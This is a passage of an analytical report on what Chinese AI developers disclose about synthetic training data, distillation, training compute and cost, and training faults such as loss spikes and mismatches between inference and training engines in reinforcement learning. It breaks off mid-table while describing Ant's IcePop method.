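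For text that is rich in factual knowledge, the process had four steps:

1. Moonshot wrote a range of prompts asking for the text in different styles and from different perspectives, with the facts unchanged.
2. It split long documents into pieces, because models tend to shorten or drop material when they have to rewrite a long text in one go. A diagram in the report appears to show excerpts of 4,096 tokens in pieces of 256.
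3. The rewriting model worked through the pieces in order, with the surrounding text as context, and Moonshot joined the results into a complete passage.
4. Moonshot compared the meaning of each new passage with the original, as an initial quality check before training.

Moonshot AI tested the effect of rewriting training text on an early version of K2, using SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. Training ten times on the original text gave 23.76% accuracy. Training ten times on a single rewriting gave 27.39%, and training once on each of ten different rewritings gave 28.94%.

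Of the total gain of 5.18 percentage points, 3.63 points, or 70%, came with the first rewriting. If the second setup contained only the rewritten version, variety can't explain that part of the gain, since the model still saw one text ten times. The new wording may have been easier to learn from, or the rewriting model may have added facts that the meaning check missed. Moonshot's experiment can't separate these explanations, and Moonshot reports only one score for each setup, with no margin of error.

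Moonshot also did not use the best-scoring setup at full scale. It rewrote each large knowledge collection at most twice, and reported "similarly encouraging results" for those collections without giving figures. The test is good evidence that rewriting helped in one small case, but weaker evidence of how much it contributed to K2.

For mathematics, Moonshot instead turned good documents into something like a student's study notes, following an earlier published project called SwallowMath, and translated mathematical material from other languages into English. Moonshot was fairly cautious about synthetic data in general, and listed factual errors, unintended toxic content and the difficulty of working at a very large scale as open problems.

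Another research group could test the main idea by taking a collection of encyclopedia articles, applying the four steps with any capable language model and comparing the three training setups. If rewriting helped there too, this would support Moonshot's general claim. The group couldn't repeat the actual experiment from this description, because Moonshot didn't include the wording of the prompts, the threshold for the meaning check or the name of the rewriting model. Moonshot released the weights of the finished base model, but the test used an earlier checkpoint.

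Outsiders also can't work out how much of K2's training data was synthetic. If Moonshot kept an original document and added two rewritten versions of about the same length, two thirds of the tokens from that document would be synthetic. This is roughly the upper limit for the rewritten knowledge collections, but their share of the 15.5 trillion tokens is unknown.

### Data that models make for themselves

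Developers rely on synthetic data even more in post-training, because they need examples of a model solving problems, using tools and correcting its mistakes, which are rare in ordinary text. For K2, Moonshot built a system that generated tasks, tools and simulated agents, then recorded attempts to complete the tasks in simulated and real environments. For K2.5, it collected the model's attempts at visual tasks during reinforcement learning and used the successful ones as new training examples.

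DeepSeek says it took a different approach with V4, first training separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and following instructions. Each specialist started from the same base model, learned from example answers in its area, and then went through reinforcement learning. Software can check the results of tasks with a clear right answer. For other tasks, DeepSeek wrote scoring guidelines and had the model itself judge the answers, which reduced the number of human ratings needed.

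DeepSeek then combined the specialists into a single model through distillation, with the specialists as teachers and the combined model as their student. The student doesn't imitate finished answers. It writes the answer itself, and the teachers show which next tokens they would have considered likely. Training reduces the difference between the two sets of probabilities, which DeepSeek measures with a quantity called the reverse KL divergence. At a given position in the text it is:

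D(S ∥ T) = Σ S(v) × log [S(v) / T(v)]

Here S(v) is the probability the student gives token v, T(v) is the probability the teacher gives it, and the sum covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero if the two agree completely. If the student gives a token a probability of 50% and the teacher gives it only 5%, that token contributes 0.5 × log(10), or about 1.15 using natural logarithms, so training pushes the student to give it a lower probability.

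This method requires the teacher model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, and it works most directly when both models use the same tokens. DeepSeek can get these probabilities from its own specialist models. A company with only a paid account for a competitor's chatbot would normally receive finished text, perhaps with probabilities for a few tokens, so it could not apply the method in this form. The "distillation" in DeepSeek's report therefore means merging its own models, and the word alone is not evidence that DeepSeek copied another company's model.

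### What the reports reveal about teacher models

Distillation is a useful test of data disclosure because the question is specific: did the developer train on output from another company's model, and if so, which model? An adequate answer would have to cover several points where such output can enter the training data.

Some chatbot-written text enters training data by accident. People post chatbot answers online, web crawlers collect them, and a model trained on the result can pick up another model's phrasing. DeepSeek's filter for auto-generated pages should remove some of this text, but a single chatbot answer copied into a forum post may not look mass-produced.

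Any other output from outside models would have been included deliberately, and the descriptions don't always specify who or what wrote the training text. Moonshot wrote that "a large language model" had rewritten K2's knowledge texts. If that was a competitor's model rather than an earlier Kimi model, K2 learned partly from the competitor's output during pretraining. DeepSeek named its own specialist models as the teachers for V4's final stage, but described the examples used to start training those specialists only as high-quality data for each domain. People, DeepSeek's own models or outside models could have written those examples. These omissions don't show that either company used a competitor's model, but a reader can't rule it out from the descriptions.

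In the summer of 2026, training data became part of a dispute between the United States and China. Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, reported that senior US officials had announced investigations into Chinese AI companies over the distillation of leading American models and had raised the possibility of sanctions, on grounds that included intellectual property theft. China's Ministry of Commerce responded that the American moves had no factual basis or legal justification. A spokesperson added that Chinese AI companies had long invested in fundamental research and combined self-reliance with open cooperation.

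The article doesn't name the officials or the accused companies, and it includes no company's reply to the accusation. It reports new products from DeepSeek, MiniMax and ByteDance, but doesn't identify them as the accused.

Neither the announcement of an investigation nor the ministry's denial establishes whether distillation took place. The ministry's quoted remarks concern the Chinese industry in general and identify no model or dataset. Better evidence would have to come from the companies on both sides. An American developer could publish records of accounts that collected its model's answers in bulk, and a Chinese developer could name the models that produced its synthetic data and describe how it used them. Similar writing styles would be much weaker evidence, since models can pick them up from ordinary web text.

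## What do they say about compute, hardware and cost?

A developer can describe the compute behind a model by giving the type and number of chips, how long they ran, the total GPU-hours, the utilisation and the cost. Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful calculation. In practice it is well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

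The six figures are related, so readers can check them against each other when a company publishes several. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives the chip type, chip count, approximate duration, GPU-hours and cost, which readers can use to estimate utilisation. DeepSeek disclosed much less about V4, its next major version. The main sections of the V4 report on infrastructure, pretraining and post-training contain none of the six figures.

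### Six figures for nine companies

The evidence for some companies is secondhand. The figures for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 and MiniMax-M1, a 2025 reasoning model, come from *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments that tabulates the published training costs of many models. The chip type for Kimi K2 comes from *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a personal blog post. As in the table of token counts, "unconfirmed" means the company may have published the figure.

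| Company and model | Chip type | Chips | Duration | GPU-hours | Utilisation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | Nvidia H800 | 2,048 | Under two months for pretraining | 2.788 million | About 35%, by calculation | $5.576 million at an assumed rental price |
| DeepSeek V4 (2026) | None named for training | None in the main sections | None in the main sections | None in the main sections | None in the main sections | None in the main sections |
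| Moonshot Kimi K2 (2025) | Nvidia H800 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Moonshot Kimi K3 (2026) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| MiniMax-M1 (2025) | Nvidia H800 | 512 | Three weeks of reinforcement learning | About 258,000 for that stage | Unconfirmed | $0.53 million for that stage |
| Ant Ling-Plus (2025) | Five unnamed types | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | 5.08 to 6.35 million yuan per trillion tokens |
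| Baidu ERNIE 4.5 (2025) | Nvidia H800 | 2,016 | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |
| Tencent Hy4 preview (2026) | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card | Not stated in the model card |
| ByteDance, Xiaomi, Meituan | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed |

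Nvidia made the H800 for the Chinese market as a version of its H100 with slower connections between chips. Four models in the table used it, all from 2024 or 2025. None of the 2026 models has a confirmed figure for GPU-hours or cost.

Readers can't work out the size of a training run from the number of chips alone, because they also need to know how fast the chips ran and for how long. If Baidu's 2,016 chips ran as fast as DeepSeek's did for V3, they could have processed about 210 billion tokens a day for ERNIE 4.5, which has 47 billion active parameters. That would be about 6 trillion tokens in a month or 19 trillion in three months.

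### Checking the figures for DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek divided the GPU-hours for V3 by stage and converted them to dollars at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour:

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the model to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

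DeepSeek also wrote that each trillion tokens of pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours, or 3.7 days on its 2,048 chips. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that comes to 2.664 million GPU-hours and 54 days, which matches the table and the stated duration of less than two months. But DeepSeek could have calculated all of these figures from the same measurement, so their agreement doesn't show that the measurement was right.

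A better check starts from the amount of arithmetic the training required. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per active parameter for each token. Two make the prediction, two pass the error back to earlier layers, and two determine how the parameter should change.

DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so its pretraining took about:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

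The 2.664 million GPU-hours are about 9.6 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing the total number of operations by this time gives about 340 trillion operations per second for each chip. Nvidia rates the H800 at about 989 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers and roughly twice that with 8-bit numbers, which are faster to process but less precise. The estimated utilisation is therefore about 35% of the 16-bit rating or 17% of the 8-bit rating. Both figures are equally valid because DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of the calculation.

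By this calculation, DeepSeek's pretraining would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours even if every chip had run nonstop at its full 8-bit speed. A total of 266,000, a tenth of the published figure, would therefore have been physically impossible.

The same method works for other models whose developers published GPU-hours. The chips in this table all have about the same rated 16-bit speed. Llama 3.1 405B is from Meta, and Apertus is a Swiss model. The Ling-Plus figures are for one trillion tokens on the fastest of Ant's chips. Ant published a cost and an hourly price, and dividing the first by the second gives the GPU-hours.

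| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | GPU-hours | Operations per second per chip | Share of 16-bit rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 2.66 million | 343 trillion | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 15 trillion | 30.84 million | 328 trillion | 33% |
| Apertus-70B | 70 billion | About 15 trillion | About 6 million | 292 trillion | 29% |
| Ling-Plus | 28.8 billion | 1 trillion | 0.23 million | 208 trillion | 21% |

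DeepSeek's figure is at the top of the range but close to Meta's, so it looks plausible. But the check can't detect a moderate error. If DeepSeek had actually used 3.5 million GPU-hours for pretraining, each chip would have averaged about 260 trillion operations per second, which would also look plausible.

*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) also estimates V3's training compute, but starts from the rule that a model should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. This gives 13.4 trillion tokens for V3's 671 billion total parameters. Its formulas then predict 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about 2.5 million GPU-hours and a cost of $2.9 million. The hours are within about 10% of DeepSeek's total, but the cost is about half. Almost all of the difference comes from the price per GPU-hour, which is about $1.16 in the prediction and $2 in DeepSeek's report. The agreement on hours is useful,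 but it depends partly on the assumption that each chip performs about 320 trillion operations per second.

### Why V3 needed fewer GPU-hours than Llama

*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3's 2.788 million GPU-hours with the 30.84 million Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, which performs comparably or worse. The paper attributes the gap to V3's mixture-of-experts design, a more efficient attention method and lower-precision arithmetic. It treats the gap as evidence that better algorithms can keep improving models even if computing power stops growing.

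The rule of thumb suggests that most of the gap comes from the number of parameters each model uses per token. Llama 3.1 405B is not a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, about 11 times as many as V3. The two models trained on similar amounts of text, and Meta's total GPU-hours were also about 11 times DeepSeek's. DeepSeek's chips had far less arithmetic to do for each token, but they did not run much faster than Meta's.

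This makes the GPU-hours easier to believe, since DeepSeek could have achieved them without an extraordinary engineering advantage. It doesn't explain how DeepSeek got such good performance from so few active parameters. The data and the experiments behind the design presumably contributed, and the GPU-hours for the final run don't include the resources spent on either.

### What the $5.576 million leaves out

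The dispute over DeepSeek's cost is mostly about what the $5.576 million represents. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* notes that some people have questioned the reliability of DeepSeek's training figures. It also quotes Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, as saying that money had "never been the problem" for the company and that the problem was restrictions on advanced chips.

DeepSeek stated the main limitation itself, writing that the costs "include only the official training of DeepSeek-V3" and exclude earlier research and ablation experiments, in which researchers change or remove one part of a design to see how much it contributes. The figure is therefore an estimate for one successful run. People who cite it as the cost of developing V3, or of building a company that could develop it, leave out a qualification that DeepSeek included in the original report.

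Nobody outside DeepSeek knows how large the excluded costs were. For example, if experiments and abandoned runs had used three times as much computing time as the final run, the total at the same rental price would have been about $22 million, before salaries, data collection and office costs.

During post-training, DeepSeek used distillation to give V3 some of the reasoning ability of a model in its R1 series. Post-training accounts for only 5,000 of V3's GPU-hours, or $10,000. The published costs cover only V3's official training, so they presumably exclude the cost of training the R1 model.

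The rental price is another assumption. DeepSeek described the 2,048 H800s as its own cluster, so it may not have paid the $2 an hour it used to value its computing time. At a hypothetical $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million to buy, excluding buildings, networking and electricity. DeepSeek could use them for many other runs, so the whole amount shouldn't be counted as a cost of V3. But a competitor without a cluster could reproduce the result for $5.576 million only if it could rent one at the assumed price.

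The reported cost of training depends heavily on the hourly price assumed for each chip. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), Ant's technical report on the first large Ling models, uses a price of 27.5 yuan an hour (about $3.80 at the exchange rate of early 2025) for a chip with the same rated speed and memory as the H800. At that price, training V3 would have cost about $10.6 million, nearly twice DeepSeek's figure, for the same chips and number of hours. GPU-hours are therefore a better basis for comparing companies than dollar figures.

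### Ant's cheaper chips

Ant argued that it could train a large model without relying on the most powerful chips. It trained Ling-Plus, which has 290 billion parameters, on 9 trillion tokens using five kinds of accelerator (a chip specialised for this type of calculation). Ant's hardware table doesn't name the chips, but it gives the specifications and what Ant called a fair cost per hour for each. The last column below, calculated from those figures, shows the hourly price per 1,000 trillion operations per second of rated speed.

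| Chip | Rated speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory (gigabytes) | Yuan per hour | Yuan per hour for 1,000 trillion operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 370 | 64 | 7 | 18.9 |
| B | 120 | 96 | 4.5 | 37.5 |
| C | 312 | 80 | 10 | 32.1 |
| D | 989 | 80 | 27.5 | 27.8 |
| E | 147 | 96 | 5.64 | 38.4 |

Ant estimated that training on a trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on chip D, the fastest of the five. A system with lower specifications would reduce the cost by 20%, to about 5.08 million yuan. At these prices, training on the full 9 trillion tokens would cost between about 46 million and 57 million yuan, or roughly $6 million to $8 million. The actual cost would depend on how Ant divided the work among the five kinds of chip.

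Chips B, C and E cost much less per hour than D but more for the same rated speed. Only A is cheaper on both measures. B, C or E could still save money if they ran closer to their rated speed than D did. A cost of 5.08 million yuan per trillion tokens implies utilisation of about 18% on A, or 30% to 36% on B, C or E. All of these rates are plausible, so readers can't tell from the prices which chips produced the saving.

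The comparison also depends on how well Ant used chip D. At 27.5 yuan an hour, 6.35 million yuan pays for about 231,000 GPU-hours. DeepSeek needed 180,000 hours for the same number of tokens, even though V3 has more active parameters than Ling-Plus. If Ant had matched DeepSeek's speed on chip D, a trillion tokens would have cost about 3.8 million yuan by the rule of thumb, less than on the lower-specification system.

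This doesn't refute Ant's estimate, which compares the systems as Ant could run them. DeepSeek had put a lot of engineering work into one kind of chip, and some of its speed came from 8-bit calculation, which three of Ant's five chips don't support. But the 20% saving is specific to Ant's software and is weak evidence that less powerful chips are cheaper in general.

Ant considered availability as well as cost. It listed the five chips from easiest to hardest to obtain, with A first and D fourth. It explained that the best chips were in short supply and that, at busy times, companies also needed them to answer users' requests. A developer that can't get enough of the fastest chips may have to use slower ones even if they save no money.

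Another problem with using several kinds of chip is that conventional training makes every chip wait for the slowest before starting the next step. Ant's method, EDiT, lets each group of chips train separately for a while before the groups combine what they have learned, so faster groups can complete more steps in that time. Ant wrote in the introduction that EDiT can reduce training time by up to 66.1%, but in the section on the method it gave 66.1% as the "speed-up ratio" in an ideal environment. If that means training runs 66.1% faster, the time would fall by only about 40%.

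### MiniMax's price for one stage

The cost figure for MiniMax-M1 covers even less than the one for DeepSeek-V3, because it includes only reinforcement learning. *Buy versus Build an LLM* reports that MiniMax used 512 H800s for three weeks at a cost of $0.53 million. Its table also gives a total of about 258,048 GPU-hours, which is exactly 512 chips multiplied by 24 hours and 21 days. This suggests that someone calculated the total by assuming every chip ran without interruption, rather than taking it from a record of actual use. The cost works out to just over $2 per GPU-hour, close to the rate DeepSeek assumed.

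MiniMax built M1 on an earlier model and gave it another 7.5 trillion tokens of pretraining before the reinforcement learning. M1 has about 46 billion active parameters, so the additional pretraining took about:

6 × 46 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

On H800s running as fast as DeepSeek's, this would have taken about 1.7 million GPU-hours, or $3.4 million at $2 an hour, which is more than six times the $0.53 million published for the reinforcement learning. Training the earlier model would add to that. The published figure is useful to a company that already has a strong model and wants to improve its reasoning, but it's a poor estimate of the cost of building M1.

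The figure is more useful for showing how training was changing. MiniMax's reinforcement learning took about 50 times as many GPU-hours as all of V3's post-training. The comparison is rough because the two models had different purposes and V3 could learn its reasoning from an R1 model. But an estimate that covers only pretraining misses more of the total when developers use a lot of compute in later stages.

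MiniMax's Hong Kong listing gives investors another source of information about its spending. A prospectus and later financial reports normally cover the whole company over a fixed period, including salaries, failed experiments and the computing power that serves customers. Model reports usually cover one model, or even one stage of its development. Company accounts are therefore better evidence of what it costs to run a developer like MiniMax, but readers can't work out M1's cost from them unless the company breaks down its spending by model.

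### Estimating the compute for V4 and Kimi K2

The table uses the same formula for both V4 models and for Kimi K2, which has about 32 billion active parameters. The last column assumes that each chip averaged 343 trillion operations per second, as in V3's pretraining.

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens | Estimated FLOP | GPU-hours at V3's speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.0 million |
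| V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 7.9 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 2.4 million |

The FLOP estimates are fairly solid because they depend on figures the developers published. V4-Pro's pretraining took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's. V4-Flash's took about a quarter less than V3's, although it trained on more than twice as many tokens. DeepSeek reported that the base version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2, a later version of V3, on most benchmarks in its own tests. If those results are right, DeepSeek got a better model with less pretraining arithmetic than V3 needed 16 months earlier.

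The GPU-hours are much less certain. Training V4-Pro would have taken about 3.9 million hours on chips that averaged twice V3's speed, and 15.7 million on chips that averaged half of it. The V4 report doesn't name the training chips, so there is no good way to choose between these figures. At $2 an hour, the middle estimate comes to about $16 million, but that is only an illustration, because the hourly price also depends on the chip.

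*Read on Kimi-K2* describes how Moonshot split Kimi K2 across its H800 chips. Moonshot divided the layers among 16 groups of chips and the experts among the 16 chips in each group, so one complete arrangement uses 256 chips. At V3's speed, 256 chips would have needed more than a year to finish pretraining, while 2,048 would have needed about seven weeks. Moonshot must therefore have run several of these arrangements in parallel, but the description doesn't include the number.

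An estimate for a single version can also leave out much of the training compute behind it. K2.5 builds on roughly 31 trillion training tokens, including those used for K2. The formula gives about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for that total, twice the figure for K2 alone.

### What the formula misses

The formula leaves out failed runs and experiments, as well as some of the computation in a successful pretraining run. For example, it omits the comparisons between tokens in attention layers, which take more compute as the text gets longer. DeepSeek started V4's pretraining with sequences of 4,000 tokens and eventually extended them to a million, although V4's attention design reduces the extra compute.

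Chips can also do the same calculation more than once. Storing every intermediate result would take too much memory, so DeepSeek discarded some of them during V4's training and recalculated them later. For the same reason, it had separate groups of chips do identical work during part of the parameter update. This repeated work uses GPU-hours, but the formula doesn't count it.

The calculation is different for reinforcement learning because the model first writes its own attempts, which takes about two operations per active parameter for each token. Training on those tokens takes another six, for a total of eight. DeepSeek's distillation method for V4 also runs a teacher model over the student's text, which adds about two more if the teacher is the same size, bringing the total to about ten. Estimating the cost also requires knowing how many tokens the model wrote.

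Even the number of tokens would not be enough to calculate GPU-hours. A model generates tokens one after another, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory, so utilisation is usually much lower than in pretraining. DeepSeek first trained more than ten specialist models with reinforcement learning, then used them as teachers for V4. It also ran hundreds of thousands of isolated software environments at once in a single cluster so that models could test code and use tools. The figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro excludes all of this, which could have been a substantial part of the total.

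### Precise engineering, missing totals

DeepSeek's silence about V4's total compute is not a sign of a superficial report. Its description of how the model uses hardware is extremely detailed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and back again, and slow connections can leave the chips idle. DeepSeek calculated how fast the connections need to be:

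1. Each expert in V4-Pro consists of three grids of parameters, each measuring *h* by *d*. At two operations per parameter, an expert needs 6*hd* operations to process a token.
2. Sending the token out takes *h* bytes and returning the result takes 2*h*, because the outgoing numbers are less precise. The total is 3*h* bytes.
3. Dividing the operations by the bytes gives 2*d*. In V4-Pro *d* is 3,072, so the chips do 6,144 operations for every byte they transfer.

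If calculation and communication happen at the same time, a chip running at 989 trillion operations per second would need a connection of about 160 gigabytes per second to avoid waiting for data. A faster connection would bring little benefit for this part of the model. Chip designers can use this result, and anyone with the model's specifications can check it, but it doesn't show how many chips DeepSeek had.

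DeepSeek tested its method for overlapping calculation and communication on both Nvidia chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, and reported that the model ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast in ordinary use. This shows that DeepSeek could run an important part of its software on Chinese hardware, but it isn't evidence that DeepSeek trained V4 on Huawei chips.

Will DePue looked in published weights for traces of the chip that produced a model's starting values. Such traces could contradict a company's account of its hardware, but a different chip may have done most of the training.

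Relative figures can also mislead readers about how much a company has disclosed. DeepSeek wrote in its V4 report that V4-Pro needs only 27% as many operations as V3.2 to process one token when the text is a million tokens long. That figure applies to running the finished model on very long texts. V4-Pro has more active parameters than V3.2, and its pretraining took about three times as much computation as V3's.

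Moonshot's claim that K3 trained about 2.5 times as efficiently as its predecessor has a similar limitation. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains that Moonshot measured this as the improvement in the model for a given amount of compute. Roughly, if the older methods needed 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain level, the new ones would need about 1.2 × 10²⁴. But K3 is much larger than its predecessor, so its total compute could still have risen. When Moonshot made the claim at launch, it did not disclose K3's active parameters, so outsiders couldn't use the formula to calculate the total.

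## What do they admit went wrong?

In their model reports, companies admit to three kinds of problem: faults during training, methods they tried and dropped, and defects in the released model. They have usually solved the first two by the time they publish. Admitting a repaired fault is fairly easy because it also shows the company's engineering skill, but admitting a defect that customers can still encounter may reduce sales.

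Comparable admissions from Baidu, ByteDance and Meituan are unconfirmed, so the giants' examples come from Ant, Xiaomi and Tencent.

### Faults during training

During training, engineers track the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token. The loss normally falls fairly smoothly. A sudden jump, or loss spike, can mean that recent updates have damaged the model. Engineers can return to an earlier saved copy (a rollback), but they lose the training done since then.

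DeepSeek gives an unusually candid account of this problem in its V4 report. Rollbacks helped only temporarily because the spikes kept coming back. DeepSeek linked them to outliers, or abnormally large values, in the mixture-of-experts layers, and found that the routing component seemed to make the outliers worse. It made two changes:

- **Anticipatory routing:** Normally, the current version of the model both chooses the experts for a token and does the calculation. DeepSeek let a slightly older version choose the experts, to break the cycle between routing and outliers. Software turned this mode on after a spike and turned it off again later. Training took about 20% longer in this mode, but DeepSeek says the overall cost was negligible.
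- **Clamping:** DeepSeek capped certain values inside the experts at 10.

DeepSeek reported that the changes kept training stable without making the model worse, but that a full understanding of why they work "remains an open question". Its account doesn't include the number of spikes or the computing time lost to them, so readers can't tell how serious the instability was.

Moonshot found a different fault before it trained Kimi K2. It wanted to use Muon, an optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training). Models learn more from each token with Muon than with the usual choice, AdamW. In a trial with a 53-billion-parameter model, Muon pushed some attention scores past 1,000. These scores determine how strongly the model relates one token to another. The Kimi Team wrote that values this high usually lead to instability.

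Moonshot's fix, QK-Clip, checks the highest score in each attention head, a unit that does its own comparison of tokens. If that score exceeds 100, QK-Clip shrinks the parameters that produce it. Each score is the product of a "query" and a "key", so to bring a score of 400 down to 100, QK-Clip in the simplest case halves the parameters for both. In K2's full training run, the highest scores quickly reached the limit of 100, then settled at lower values after about 30% of the run.

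Moonshot says K2's pretraining had no loss spikes. It published the unsmoothed loss for every step except the very beginning. The curve is better evidence than the claim alone, although outsiders can't check it against the original logs. The exploding scores occurred in the trial, not in the final model, and the repair became one of the report's main selling points.

In its technical report *MiniMax-M1* (2025), MiniMax listed more faults than either of the other two companies. The table shows four of them. A gradient is the signal an optimizer uses to adjust each parameter, and a reward model scores answers that software can't check by a simple rule.

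| Fault | MiniMax's explanation | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients suddenly exploded when MiniMax extended the training texts too quickly | Earlier layers couldn't keep up with changes in later ones | Extend the texts in four stages, from 32,000 to 1 million tokens |
| Some answers became extremely long and repetitive | The model became almost certain of each token once it entered a loop | Stop after 3,000 tokens in a row with a probability above 99% |
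| The ends of long answers turned into garbled text | Bad answers grew longer faster than good ones, so negative corrections built up near the end | Stop loops early, rebalance the corrections and limit their size |
| The reward model preferred longer answers regardless of their quality | A bias towards length | Monitor answer lengths during training and recalibrate the reward model |

MiniMax presents the first three problems as solved. The fourth needed continuing attention because the bias often returned even after MiniMax tried to remove it before training.

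MiniMax also found that a standard optimizer setting could stop the model from learning properly. The optimizer, AdamW, divides each gradient by its typical size plus a small constant that prevents division by zero. The default constant in VeRL, a reinforcement learning package, is 10⁻⁸, but most of M1's gradients were smaller than 10⁻¹⁴. For a steady gradient of 10⁻¹⁴, the default would shrink the update to about a millionth of its intended size. MiniMax lowered the constant to 10⁻¹⁵, which would keep the update at about 90% of its intended size. Other developers can check for this problem simply by comparing their own gradients with the constant.

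### Two probabilities for the same text

The startup MiniMax and the technology giant Ant both reported another fault in reinforcement learning. At this stage, developers usually use a fast inference engine to generate the model's attempts at a task and a separate training engine to calculate how to change the parameters. Both engines use the same parameters, so in theory they should give every token the same probability.

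In practice, rounding makes the probabilities slightly different. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it calculates 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it rounds back to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds to 101. The two engines add numbers in different orders, and a language model performs billions of additions for each token.

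A round of reinforcement learning has four steps:

1. The inference engine writes several attempts at each problem. In the main reasoning stage for Ring-1T, its trillion-parameter reasoning model, Ant used 480 problems per round and eight attempts at each.
2. Software scores the attempts. In a common method called GRPO, it subtracts the group's average score and divides by the spread of the scores. If two of eight attempts are right and earn one point each, they end up with about +1.7, and the six wrong ones with about −0.6.
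3. The training engine changes the parameters to make tokens in the better attempts more likely and tokens in the worse ones less likely.
4. The inference engine loads the new parameters and writes the next attempts.

The third step works properly only if the attempts are a fair sample from the training engine's probabilities. If the inference engine gives a token a probability of 10% and the training engine gives it 5%, the token will appear twice as often as it should and have twice the influence it should on the update. The distorted update then affects the next set of attempts, and nothing in the basic method corrects the mismatch between the two engines.

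Ant's technical report on Ring-1T, *Every Step Evolves* (2025), includes a theorem about how this mismatch can grow:

δ(next step) ≥ (1 + ημ/2) × δ(current step)

Here δ is the difference between the two engines' probabilities (measured by KL divergence), μ is the size of each update, and η is a positive constant. The theorem shows that, under certain conditions, the mismatch can compound. If it grew by 1% per step, it would double in about 70 steps. Ant adds that the problem is worse for models that write long chains of reasoning.

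### Why expert routing makes it worse

In a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, a tiny rounding error usually changes the result only slightly. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router either selects or skips each expert. If it has to select eight experts and the eighth and ninth have almost equal scores, a tiny error can swap them. The token then goes through a different set of parameters, which can change the output by much more than the original error.

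*Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), from Xiaomi and Peking University, measured this effect. The researchers ran Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba, on 2,048 mathematics problems in an inference engine. They then ran the roughly 20 million tokens in its answers through a training engine and compared the probabilities the two engines assigned to each token.

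About 10% of the routing decisions differed between the two engines. Each token passes through dozens of routers, so 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The KL divergence between the engines was 0.00154 for the mixture-of-experts model and 0.00064 for a dense Qwen3 model. Tokens whose probabilities differed between the engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the dense one.

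When an expert is swapped, the training engine may also adjust an expert that wasn't used to write the attempt and fail to correct the one that was. In one of the study's experiments, ordinary GRPO training collapsed at step 120.

Ma and colleagues' fix, Rollout Routing Replay (R3), records which experts the inference engine used and makes the training engine use the same ones. This reduced the KL divergence to 0.00075 and removed almost 90% of the gap between the mixture-of-experts model and the dense one. This result is strong evidence that routing causes most of the additional mismatch.

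*Relax* (2026), a paper about a different training system, provides an outside check on R3. R3 reduced a related measure of the mismatch by about 38% on both systems in the test. But rewards followed the same path with and without R3, so the mismatch had done no visible harm in that experiment. R3 made each step 32% slower on one system and 1.9% slower on the other, compared with 3.45% in Ma and colleagues' own test.

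Xiaomi took part in this research, but the experiments used Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Xiaomi therefore wasn't admitting a fault in its own MiMo models, and the results don't show whether they had it.

### How MiniMax and Ant repaired the mismatch

MiniMax noticed the fault because M1's rewards stopped growing. It compared the two engines layer by layer and traced most of the error to unusually large values at the output layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. Computers round large numbers more coarsely. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the available numbers around 20 are 0.125 apart, so rounding can change a score by up to 0.0625, which changes a token's odds against another token by about 6%.

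MiniMax switched the output layer to 32-bit numbers, which are about 65,000 times as finely spaced as bfloat16 numbers. *MiniMax-M1* reports that the correlation between the two engines' probabilities rose from "approximately 0.9x to 0.99x" and stayed stable throughout training. The model's rewards began to rise again.

Ant took a different approach with IcePop, which leaves the causes of the mismatch in place but limits the damage. For each token, IcePop divides the training engine's probability by the inference engine's. It uses the result as a weight if it is between 0.5 and 5, and ignores the token otherwise:

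| Inference engine | Training engine | Ratio | What IcePop does |
|---|---|---|---|
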